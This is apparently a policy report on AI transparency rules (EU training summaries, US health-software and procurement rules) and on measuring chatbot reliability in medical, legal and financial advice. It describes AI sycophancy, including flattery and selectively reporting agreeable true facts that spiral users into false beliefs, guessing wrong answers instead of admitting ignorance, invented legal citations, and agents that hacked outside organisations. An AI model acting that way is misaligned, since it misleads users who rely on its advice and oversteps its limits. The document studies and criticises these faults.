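OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. The seven-page summary discloses that OpenAI used Common Crawl, collected web pages with its own crawler from about March 2013 to May 2026, and generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models. The template requires a list of the internet domains that supplied most of the crawled content, but OpenAI instead gives categories such as "legal and government resources".

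OpenAI ticked "no" for user data from interactions with the model and "yes" for data from interactions with its other products. It added that it "may use" people's conversations in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to train its models, including this one. Perhaps OpenAI took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which the public had not yet used. Some conversations probably went into the training, but the summary does not state whether OpenAI also used people's ratings of the answers. It does not mention reward models or instructions to raters either. Its only example of human-made data is sample office work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals.

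OpenAI adds that the information on types and quantities of data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". So it could probably start rewarding the model for good user ratings later without updating the summary.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, naming eight models from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google describes post-training in one sentence, saying that the data included "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". This is vague, but it is more informative about post-training than OpenAI's seven pages because it confirms that people's preferences helped to shape the models. Google also states that it trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. It does not disclose whose preferences it collected, on what kinds of question,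 or with what instructions. It also does not disclose whether Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same post-training as Gemini 3 Pro, which came out at least six months earlier.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin independently rates these summaries for transparency and usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both, which shows that a company can complete the template properly, though Pleias trains on openly licensed data and so has less reason to withhold details. The lab is mainly concerned with people who want to enforce their rights over data, so a top grade doesn't show that a developer has explained its training rewards.

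The documents can also be hard to find. AIAL's researchers came across some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the rest of the model's documentation. A person investigating one model might need its system card, EU summary, California disclosure, release notes and several blog posts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and information about training under 38.

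Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers rarely revise the documentation after a major change to a model or its training, which is a more serious fault than inconsistent headings. They propose a common set of fields that software can read. They had language models score 50 models' documentation against such a scheme for less than $3 in total, so checking for gaps would be cheap. The scores measure how detailed the documentation is, not whether it is true. The scheme gives sycophancy tests 2 points out of 100 and training data 7, and has no separate entry for rewards or rater instructions, which matter most for flattery.

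### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not fine anyone for ignoring the Article 53 duties in the first year after they began in August 2025. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary using the official template. OpenAI and Google had offered only very brief descriptions in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

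The AI Office's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers took effect on 2 August, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Several developers published their training summaries shortly before then. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July, although it was due by November 2025, when the model entered the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the counts for early August. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and its list of models that seem to lack one has grown to 46.

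This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of fines made companies publish. That prospect did much less to improve what they published. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template clearly requires this.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, so the bank can now turn to the office if a developer will not give it the information in Annex XII. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, adds that the office is investigating whether developers are complying with the duty to publish summaries.

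In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, and its questions dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These are the most prominent requests, and their focus is understandable for a new regulator. But it means that the power to ask what a model is optimised for, which is the most useful one for understanding sycophancy, may go unused for some time.

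### Published aims and achieved aims

A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Neither AB 2013 nor Article 53 requires one. Signatories to the EU's Safety and Security chapter must describe to the AI Office the principles they intend a model to follow, but don't have to publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications anyway, and both are much easier to read than any of the training summaries.

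On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the model should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

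This may be a sensible way to guide a model, but it makes the document less useful to an outsider who wants to check for flattery. A specific rule, such as one against opening an answer with praise, is easy to test, but "care" is much harder, and the values can conflict. If the woman with the medication writes that she only wants support, faithfulness to her instructions might favour encouragement, while honesty and harm minimisation favour a warning. A reader can see which considerations OpenAI wants the model to weigh, but has to guess how the model would weigh them in her case.

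Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the long version published in January 2026, also relies mainly on judgement and explains its reasons at length. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and not to flatter people. The company says it uses the constitution in training, including to produce training data. It also concedes that its methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as described. It found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, which is the kind of gap it had in mind.

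A specification is evidence of what a company wants, and it gives critics a standard to hold the company to. To show that training achieved what the specification describes, a developer would need to test the model. Suppose a specification says that a model should not withdraw a correct warning merely because the user objects. The developer could run 500 conversations in which the user objects, using both the old and new versions of the model. If the old version withdrew the warning in 60 of them and the new one in 20, the rate fell from 12% to 4%. That would be good evidence that the model follows this rule better, but not that it gives less undeserved praise. To show that training on the specification caused the improvement, the developer would also have to compare the new version with one that skipped that part of the training.

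OpenAI came closest to this with GPT-5, when it disclosed both the reward for low sycophancy and the scores that followed, so readers could connect the aim, the reward and the result. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, readers had only been told the aim.

### Who would have known about the user ratings?

Suppose a developer repeated that update under today's rules, with the same new reward for good user ratings. The table shows which documents might reveal it.

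| Document | Who can read it | Would it reveal the new reward? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 disclosure | Anyone | Possibly, as a type of label, but not if worded like OpenAI's |
| EU public summary | Anyone | Probably not; it might show only that the developer trained on user data |
| Annex XII information | Businesses building on the model | No |
| Annex XI file or Model Documentation Form | The AI Office, on request | Probably, if the developer is specific about what the model optimises for |
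| Behaviour specification | Anyone | No |
| System card | Anyone | Only if the developer issues one for the update and chooses to mention the reward |

In 2025 the public learned of the training reward only from OpenAI's second account of the update, eight days after the release began. Today an EU official might find out sooner, but would first need a reason to ask about a routine update. A company that already trains on its users' conversations could give the public the same answers about its training before and after adding such a reward.

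OpenAI could have disclosed the change in one sentence of the release notes: "We now also reward answers that users rate highly." This would not have revealed the weight of the reward or any of its data. It would have given outsiders a reason to run the public sycophancy tests on the new version as soon as it appeared, though it would not have proved that the model had become sycophantic, since people also give a thumbs-up to correct answers.

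## Reliability evidence for medical, legal, financial and personal advice

Developers and outsiders can both measure how reliable a model's advice is. But the rules that require reporting the results mostly cover specialised tools and government purchases, and barely apply to the general chatbots that most people ask for advice.

### Four measures of reliability

The simplest measure is accuracy:

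$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as equally bad. That is reasonable in an exam but not for a patient, who may take an invented dose but would probably ring a pharmacist if the model admitted ignorance. A second measure separates the two:

$$\text{rate of wrong guessing} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions the model did not get right}}$$

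Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, the first model answers 240 wrongly and the second answers 16 wrongly. Both answer "I don't know" to the rest.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 240 | 16 |
| "I don't know" | 160 | 384 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Rate of wrong guessing | 60% (240/400) | 4% (16/400) |
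| Willingness to say "I don't know" | 40% (160/400) | 96% (384/400) |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 29% (240/840) | 3% (16/616) |

The bottom row matters most to someone who has already received an answer. A developer that published only accuracy would make the two models look equal. It would also have a reason to train its models to guess rather than admit ignorance, since a guess is sometimes correct and raises the accuracy score.

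A low rate of wrong guessing isn't enough either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A tester asks the model how sure it is of each answer, sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\bigr|$$

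Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 500 answers, of which 400 are right, and 60% confidence to another 500, of which 300 are right. The first group is off by 10 percentage points and the second by none, so the calibration error is 5 points. A model can score perfectly on this measure without being much use. If it assigned 60% confidence to every answer and got 60% right, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to trust.

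Consistency is how often a model gives the same advice when someone asks the same thing again:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{pairs of answers to the same question that agree}}{\text{all pairs of answers to the same question}}$$

Suppose a tester describes the same symptoms to a model ten times, and it recommends emergency care seven times and a routine appointment three times. The ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 24 agree (21 for emergency care and 3 for the appointment), so the model's consistency is 53%. Most users ask only once, so a user told to book a routine appointment would never learn that the model usually recommends emergency care.

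Users also phrase the same question in different ways. One test in Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* therefore checks whether a model's decisions stay consistent when the tester reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question. A model can pass such a test while being wrong every time, so consistency results need accuracy results alongside them.

### How much leading models differ

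AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields including health, law and business. It also measures the rate of wrong guessing, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku had much lower accuracy (16%) and a much lower hallucination rate (26%). Only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

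Models have since learned a great deal, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers per 100 questions, Fable's rate of wrong guessing and Opus's accuracy are approximate because they are calculated from the firm's other figures.

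| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Rate of wrong guessing | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 57% | 12 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, because there are few such questions. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. That may suit trivia questions, but a wrong drug dose can do much more harm than a right one does good. On these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital and a student could therefore sensibly choose different models from the same table, as long as they had both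 the accuracy and the rate of wrong guessing.

OpenAI's models guess more than Google's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose accuracy is second only to Fable's. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 50% a few weeks before, so the newer model is more likely to guess when it doesn't know. A customer who upgraded couldn't notice this from the answers, which look much the same whether or not the model is guessing.

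Results also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of wrong guesses was 11% on high effort and 4% on medium. The headline of Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the lower figure without stating the effort setting.

"Hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September at first gave a rate of 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026), but the company changed the number within the hour. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor. The figures almost certainly come from different tests. A developer that counts false statements as a share of everything the model writes, mostly in response to easy questions, will get a much smaller number than a tester that counts only the questions the model can't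 answer. A law requiring developers to publish a hallucination rate would have to specify what to divide by.

AA-Omniscience is a limited measure of how reliable a model's advice is. It tests what a model can recall, and a chatbot that searches the web may make fewer mistakes. Its questions are also clear and have known answers, whereas people who want advice often don't know what to ask.

### What happens when a patient asks

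A model may be able to produce the right answer and still fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios of the kind people face at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

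Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient.

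| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

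Much of the information never reached the models. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they saw the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models could have asked for the missing details, as a doctor would.

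Even more information was lost after the models replied, because participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were not very good at picking the right ones. Some relied on tone. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a confident tone is a poor guide unless the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

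In the same study, two users sent the model very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Developers usually report medical ability as a score on exam questions. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions on the same conditions, and found that a model could score above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The simulated patients were not a good substitute for real participants, because they did better, varied less, and barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about sycophancy tests that use simulated users, including Anthropic's and Huang's, though nobody has shown that they fail in the same way.

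Some features of the study may have made the chatbots look worse than they are. The participants weren't ill, and each received £2.25, so they had less reason than a real patient to keep asking questions. The control group could use the National Health Service's website, and people without such a good source might gain more from a chatbot. The models date from 2024, and today's models know more medicine and may ask better questions. But they still depend on what the user tells them, and the user still has to decide what to do with the reply, so better knowledge alone would not close the gap.

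The evidence on newer models comes mostly from tests without patients. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The models had to classify each case as needing emergency care, other medical care or self-care. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although models that reason before answering had improved at recognising cases that needed no doctor. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider literature, found that the ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care relied mainly on people's own reports of their use and opinions.

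*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of the problem the "preformulation gap". Exam questions present a tidy case, but in a clinic the doctor has to work one out from a patient's vague complaint, which is often most of the diagnosis. The paper cites an older study of 80 new patients in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of them. It proposes scoring what a model does before the case is clear, including whether it asks the key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan, such as a woman's decision to stop her medication.

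A developer could afford to test its models with people. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants about £3,000 in total. The doctors' time and the analysis must have cost more, but the sums are trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The delay is a bigger problem, since collecting the data took eight weeks and developers update their models every month or two. A developer could run such a study once a year and use quicker tests for the updates in between.

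### Legal, financial and personal advice

The evidence outside medicine is thinner, and much of it concerns professionals. In law, the most visible failures are invented citations. According to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court fined lawyers more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. These numbers can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI, and courts have also become more alert to the problem. But they show that people often fail to check an answer even when they have the training and the duty to do so.

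An invented case is also unusually easy to catch, since the other side's lawyer will look it up. But if a chatbot tells a tenant she has 30 days to respond to an eviction notice when she has 10, no one may ever trace her missed deadline to the chatbot.

Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This suits legal work, because one false statement can ruin a contract or a brief. But the model receives the source documents with the task, and a tenant may not know which clause of her lease matters, so the benchmark does not test the preformulation gap.

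Sound financial advice can still lose money, so a tester can't judge it by one person's results. Questions with fixed answers, such as the fee on an early withdrawal, are easier to test, and these are mostly what a bank's chatbot gets. 𝜏³-Banking, another benchmark on Artificial Analysis' list, tests whether a model can navigate a financial company's large collection of documents and complete a customer's request, but not whether the request was wise. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved real investment choices, but it measured how far the chatbot favoured people's existing leanings more than how good its advice was.

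Much personal advice can't be scored for accuracy, because questions such as whether someone should leave her husband have no agreed right answer. Testers can still measure consistency by describing the same quarrel from each side and seeing whether the model changes its verdict, which is close to how researchers test for sycophancy. They can also check factual claims within the advice, such as descriptions of the signs of an abusive relationship.

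### The EU's accuracy rules

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to disclose accuracy, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to include the system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. Article 13 requires them to describe known circumstances that could affect this accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions go to the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, which doesn't have to show them to patients or customers.

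The law doesn't specify the metrics. A company could declare that its system is 92% accurate and leave out how often it guesses, unless a technical standard or a regulator requires more.

The list of high-risk uses covers many decisions about people but little of the advice they ask for. It includes systems that assess whether someone is creditworthy or help a judge interpret the law, but not systems that advise a borrower whether to take a loan or tell a tenant what the law means. It covers medicine better, including systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. The Act as adopted also counts AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body.

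None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products such as medical devices. The delay is meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply, which is a fair reason here because without a standard each company would choose its own accuracy metric.

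### US health software and medical devices

The United States already has a disclosure rule in force for medical AI, although the government wants to remove the relevant part. The HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for electronic health records. It requires developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each AI tool they supply with it. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes these as standard categories covering how the developer built, validated and maintains the tool. They include measures of its performance. For some attributes, such as tests on data from elsewhere, a developer may state that it has no information, which at least lets a hospital see that nobody did the test.

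The duty began in January 2025, and about a year later ONC proposed to abolish it in a rule called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that the proposal would "fully remove" the requirements, which the agency calls AI "model cards". Overall, the proposal would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and change seven. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, so the 31 attributes remained in the rules.

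ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Healthcare Dive adds that the agency considered many of the 60 criteria redundant or too burdensome for companies. On utility, one year was hardly long enough to find out whether patients benefited. The list may also be more useful to a hospital's purchasing committee than to a busy doctor, who is unlikely to read 31 entries about a tool before using it. A committee can use the same list to compare two products, and without the rule it would find it hard to get comparable information from reluctant vendors.

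California's attorney general (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to the agency. The comparison is apt, but it only partly supports the letter's case. Many shoppers ignore nutrition labels, although manufacturers sometimes change a recipe to improve the information on the label.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices tell users how the device performed in testing, what data it was tested on, and what its known limitations are. It suggested a model card as one way to do this. FDA guidance isn't binding, but companies have good reason to follow it because the agency decides whether to approve their devices.

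In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as medical devices, provided that, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption encourages companies to show doctors the evidence behind an answer, such as the guideline it came from, but doesn't require them to publish how often the answers are right. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, so a chatbot sold as a self-diagnosis tool could be a medical device.

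A general chatbot mostly avoids the FDA's medical device rules and the EU's high-risk AI rules because its developer doesn't present it as a product for the uses they cover. Both sets of rules rely largely on the use a company intends for its product, as shown by its instructions and advertising. A developer can state that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, even if its own logs record people using it that way. The FDA can consider other evidence of intent despite such a disclaimer, but widespread use alone may not be enough.

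### Federal purchasing

The US government can also ask for reliability evidence as a customer. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 on how federal agencies should buy language models. The memo's main purpose is political neutrality. But the office also expects models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

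Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way for users to give feedback. The card must include summaries of the training process, known risks and "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. ExecutiveGov notes that agencies may ask for more, including information on post-training and changes other companies made to the model, but should avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

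The memo leaves the choice of benchmarks open, so a vendor could report its model's accuracy and omit how often the model guesses wrong. That omission would fit poorly with the memo's aim of having models acknowledge uncertainty, and an agency could insist on both figures. The information an agency gets may also depend on the seller. According to the memo, as quoted in GovExec (2025), agencies can expect "more information generally being available from sources closer to the original LLM developer". A reseller may have little beyond the public system card.

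OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It is in force and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Developers give their evidence to the agency, and the memo does not require anyone to publish it. But federal contracts are valuable enough to give developers a reason to prepare the evidence, and those that do could publish it with almost no extra work.

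### The same model in a hospital and at home

Suppose a doctor asks a tool in the hospital's record software whether a patient can stop taking a certain drug all at once. That evening, the woman in the hard case asks the same question to a general chatbot that runs on the same model.

| Rule | Hospital tool | General chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Yes, to the software's users, if the tool comes with certified record software | No |
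| FDA expectations | Performance and limits, if the tool is a medical device | No, unless the developer intends it for diagnosis or treatment |
| M-26-04 | Benchmark scores, to the agency, if a federal hospital buys the tool | No |
| EU Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy and metrics, to the hospital, from August 2028 if it is a high-risk medical device | No, unless its intended use is high-risk |

Every "yes" for the hospital in the table is conditional. HTI-1 requires the source attributes only for tools supplied as part of certified health software, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. It requires nothing if the hospital buys the tool separately or the doctor types the question into an ordinary chatbot on her phone. If ONC adopts HTI-5 as proposed, the first row will read "no" on both sides.

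The woman at home gets none of this evidence, however these conditions turn out. The public summary under Article 53 of the AI Act won't help her either, because it covers only training data. Yet she needs the evidence more than the doctor does. The doctor knows which details to include and can often recognise a bad answer, while she may leave out the dose or another drug she takes, and can judge the reply by little except its tone.

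Giving her the hospital's figures would not be enough. The hospital tool may search a drug database before it answers and may instruct the model to be cautious. Any accuracy figure for it would apply only when a doctor is asking. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, but only about a third of people using them did so. She would therefore need figures from a test of the chatbot itself, preferably with members of the public.

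She would also need to know which model had answered her. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a safety test of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, could identify the models only by their on-screen names, such as "GPT-5.5 Instant", because the chat interfaces didn't show the exact version. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, researchers and users can't tell whether a published test still applies to it. The developer could solve this by showing a version number in the chat window and putting the same number on its test results.

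## The argument for a legal duty to disclose

None of the laws described so far would tell the woman at home how often her chatbot flatters people or gets their medical questions wrong. The case for a law that did so rests on five premises:

1. Users and deployers cannot see these faults for themselves.
2. Developers will not disclose enough of what they know unless a law makes them.
3. Published results can be informative.
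4. Somebody will act on the results.
5. The benefits exceed the costs.

The argument needs all five premises. If users could spot flattery unaided, or if developers published good figures anyway, a legal duty would add little but paperwork. If nobody acted on the figures, publishing them would be pointless. Whether the results can be trusted and what disclosure costs are separate questions, and the other three premises can be tested without settling them.

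### What users can see for themselves

Users mostly judge an answer by how it reads, and flattering answers read well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the replies that took their side, so someone who tries several chatbots before choosing one may well pick the most sycophantic.

However, some evidence suggests that users can recognise sycophancy themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful, and ChatGPT users noticed the April 2025 update within days. In both cases the flattery was heavy, and milder flattery is harder to recognise.

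Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain how long chatbot conversations can leave people convinced of something outlandish. They modelled a user who has no vanity or carelessness to blame, because she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and at first thinks either answer equally likely. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

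1. She voices an opinion. The surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot draws two new pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability $\pi$ it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
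4. She updates her belief.

If she trusts the chatbot, each worrying headline multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Twelve more worrying headlines than reassuring ones are enough to make her 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often she became that sure within 100 rounds.

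This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Sycophancy in 10% of replies made it significantly more common. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations, because the user became certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the danger but does not remove it. A true headline about vaccines picked at random is worrying 40% of the time. If the user voices doubts about vaccines and the chatbot picks the more agreeable of two true headlines, it can offer a worrying one 64% of the time, since both are reassuring in only 36% of rounds (0.6²). The user would not detect this selection by checking the headlines, because they are all true.

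Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, without telling her how often. She began by treating every sycophancy rate $\pi$ as equally likely and updated her estimate from the replies. The warning helped a lot, especially against very sycophantic chatbots, which she soon recognized. But chatbots that were sycophantic in 10–50% of replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. She also did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts than with one that made them up, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

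These results count against relying on a general warning, but not against publishing a rate, which the paper did not test. By the same mathematics, a user who knew $\pi$ exactly would have at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, however sycophantic the chatbot was, because she would weigh each reply correctly. If she knew that the chatbot always picked the more agreeable of two true headlines, a worrying one would multiply her odds on the falsehood by only 1.3. A reassuring one would divide them by 2.25, because it would mean that neither headline was worrying. For a user who has only the general warning, the 1-in-99 limit holds on average across the possible values of $\pi$, but not at each value.

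Real people would benefit less. Chandra and colleagues cite the transcripts of two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. In other studies they cite, some people who noticed the flattery didn't mind it. One described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A published sycophancy rate would also be an average over the developer's test conversations. The rate could be much higher when a user discusses their own marriage with the chatbot's memory switched on.

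Deployers are better placed than users to find a model's faults. A bank can test its chatbot before customers see it, and academics can test any public model, as Cheng and colleagues did with eleven models. This is a serious objection to the first premise, because others can find faults that are hidden from users. But outsiders usually start testing after release, with questions they wrote or collected themselves. They can't see how often the model flatters real users, or what the developer changed in training. The premise therefore holds for users and for training records, but only partly for the model's behaviour.

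### Why good developers might disclose unprompted

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known argument that disclosure laws are often unnecessary. Suppose four developers' models flatter users in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of conversations, and customers know the figures but not which belongs to whom. If all four stay silent, customers expect about 19% from each, so the developer at 5% gains by publishing its figure. The other three now average 23%, so the developer at 10% publishes too. The last two average 30%, so the one at 20% publishes. Customers can then infer that the remaining developer's figure is 40%, even if it stays silent.

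This process, called unravelling, works only under demanding conditions. Jin and Leslie point out in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), a study of restaurant hygiene, that it requires information that can be verified at no cost. Sycophancy results don't qualify, because developers mostly run private tests and grade themselves. If customers can't check the results, the developer with a rate of 40% can also claim 5%.

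Market pressure will also lead companies to disclose only if customers notice when a company publishes no results and think worse of it. Few Gemini users probably knew that Google published no sycophancy figure for it in 2025. A missing result doesn't prove that the result was bad, since the developer may never have run the test, as OpenAI had not before the GPT-4o update. Customers would also have to prefer the product with better results, which is doubtful when people enjoy being flattered.

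Restaurants in Los Angeles County offer a real-world test of the theory. Inspectors had scored their hygiene for years, but restaurants did not display the results until 1998, when the county began issuing a standard grade card for the window. Some cities took months to make display compulsory, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to show the card. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene improved almost as much under voluntary display as under compulsory display, though they caution that restaurants may have been preparing for a rule they expected. If the result holds, most of the improvement came from having a standard grade from a trusted inspector, and compulsion added little. A legislature might then do better to fund a common sycophancy test than to order every developer to publish its own.

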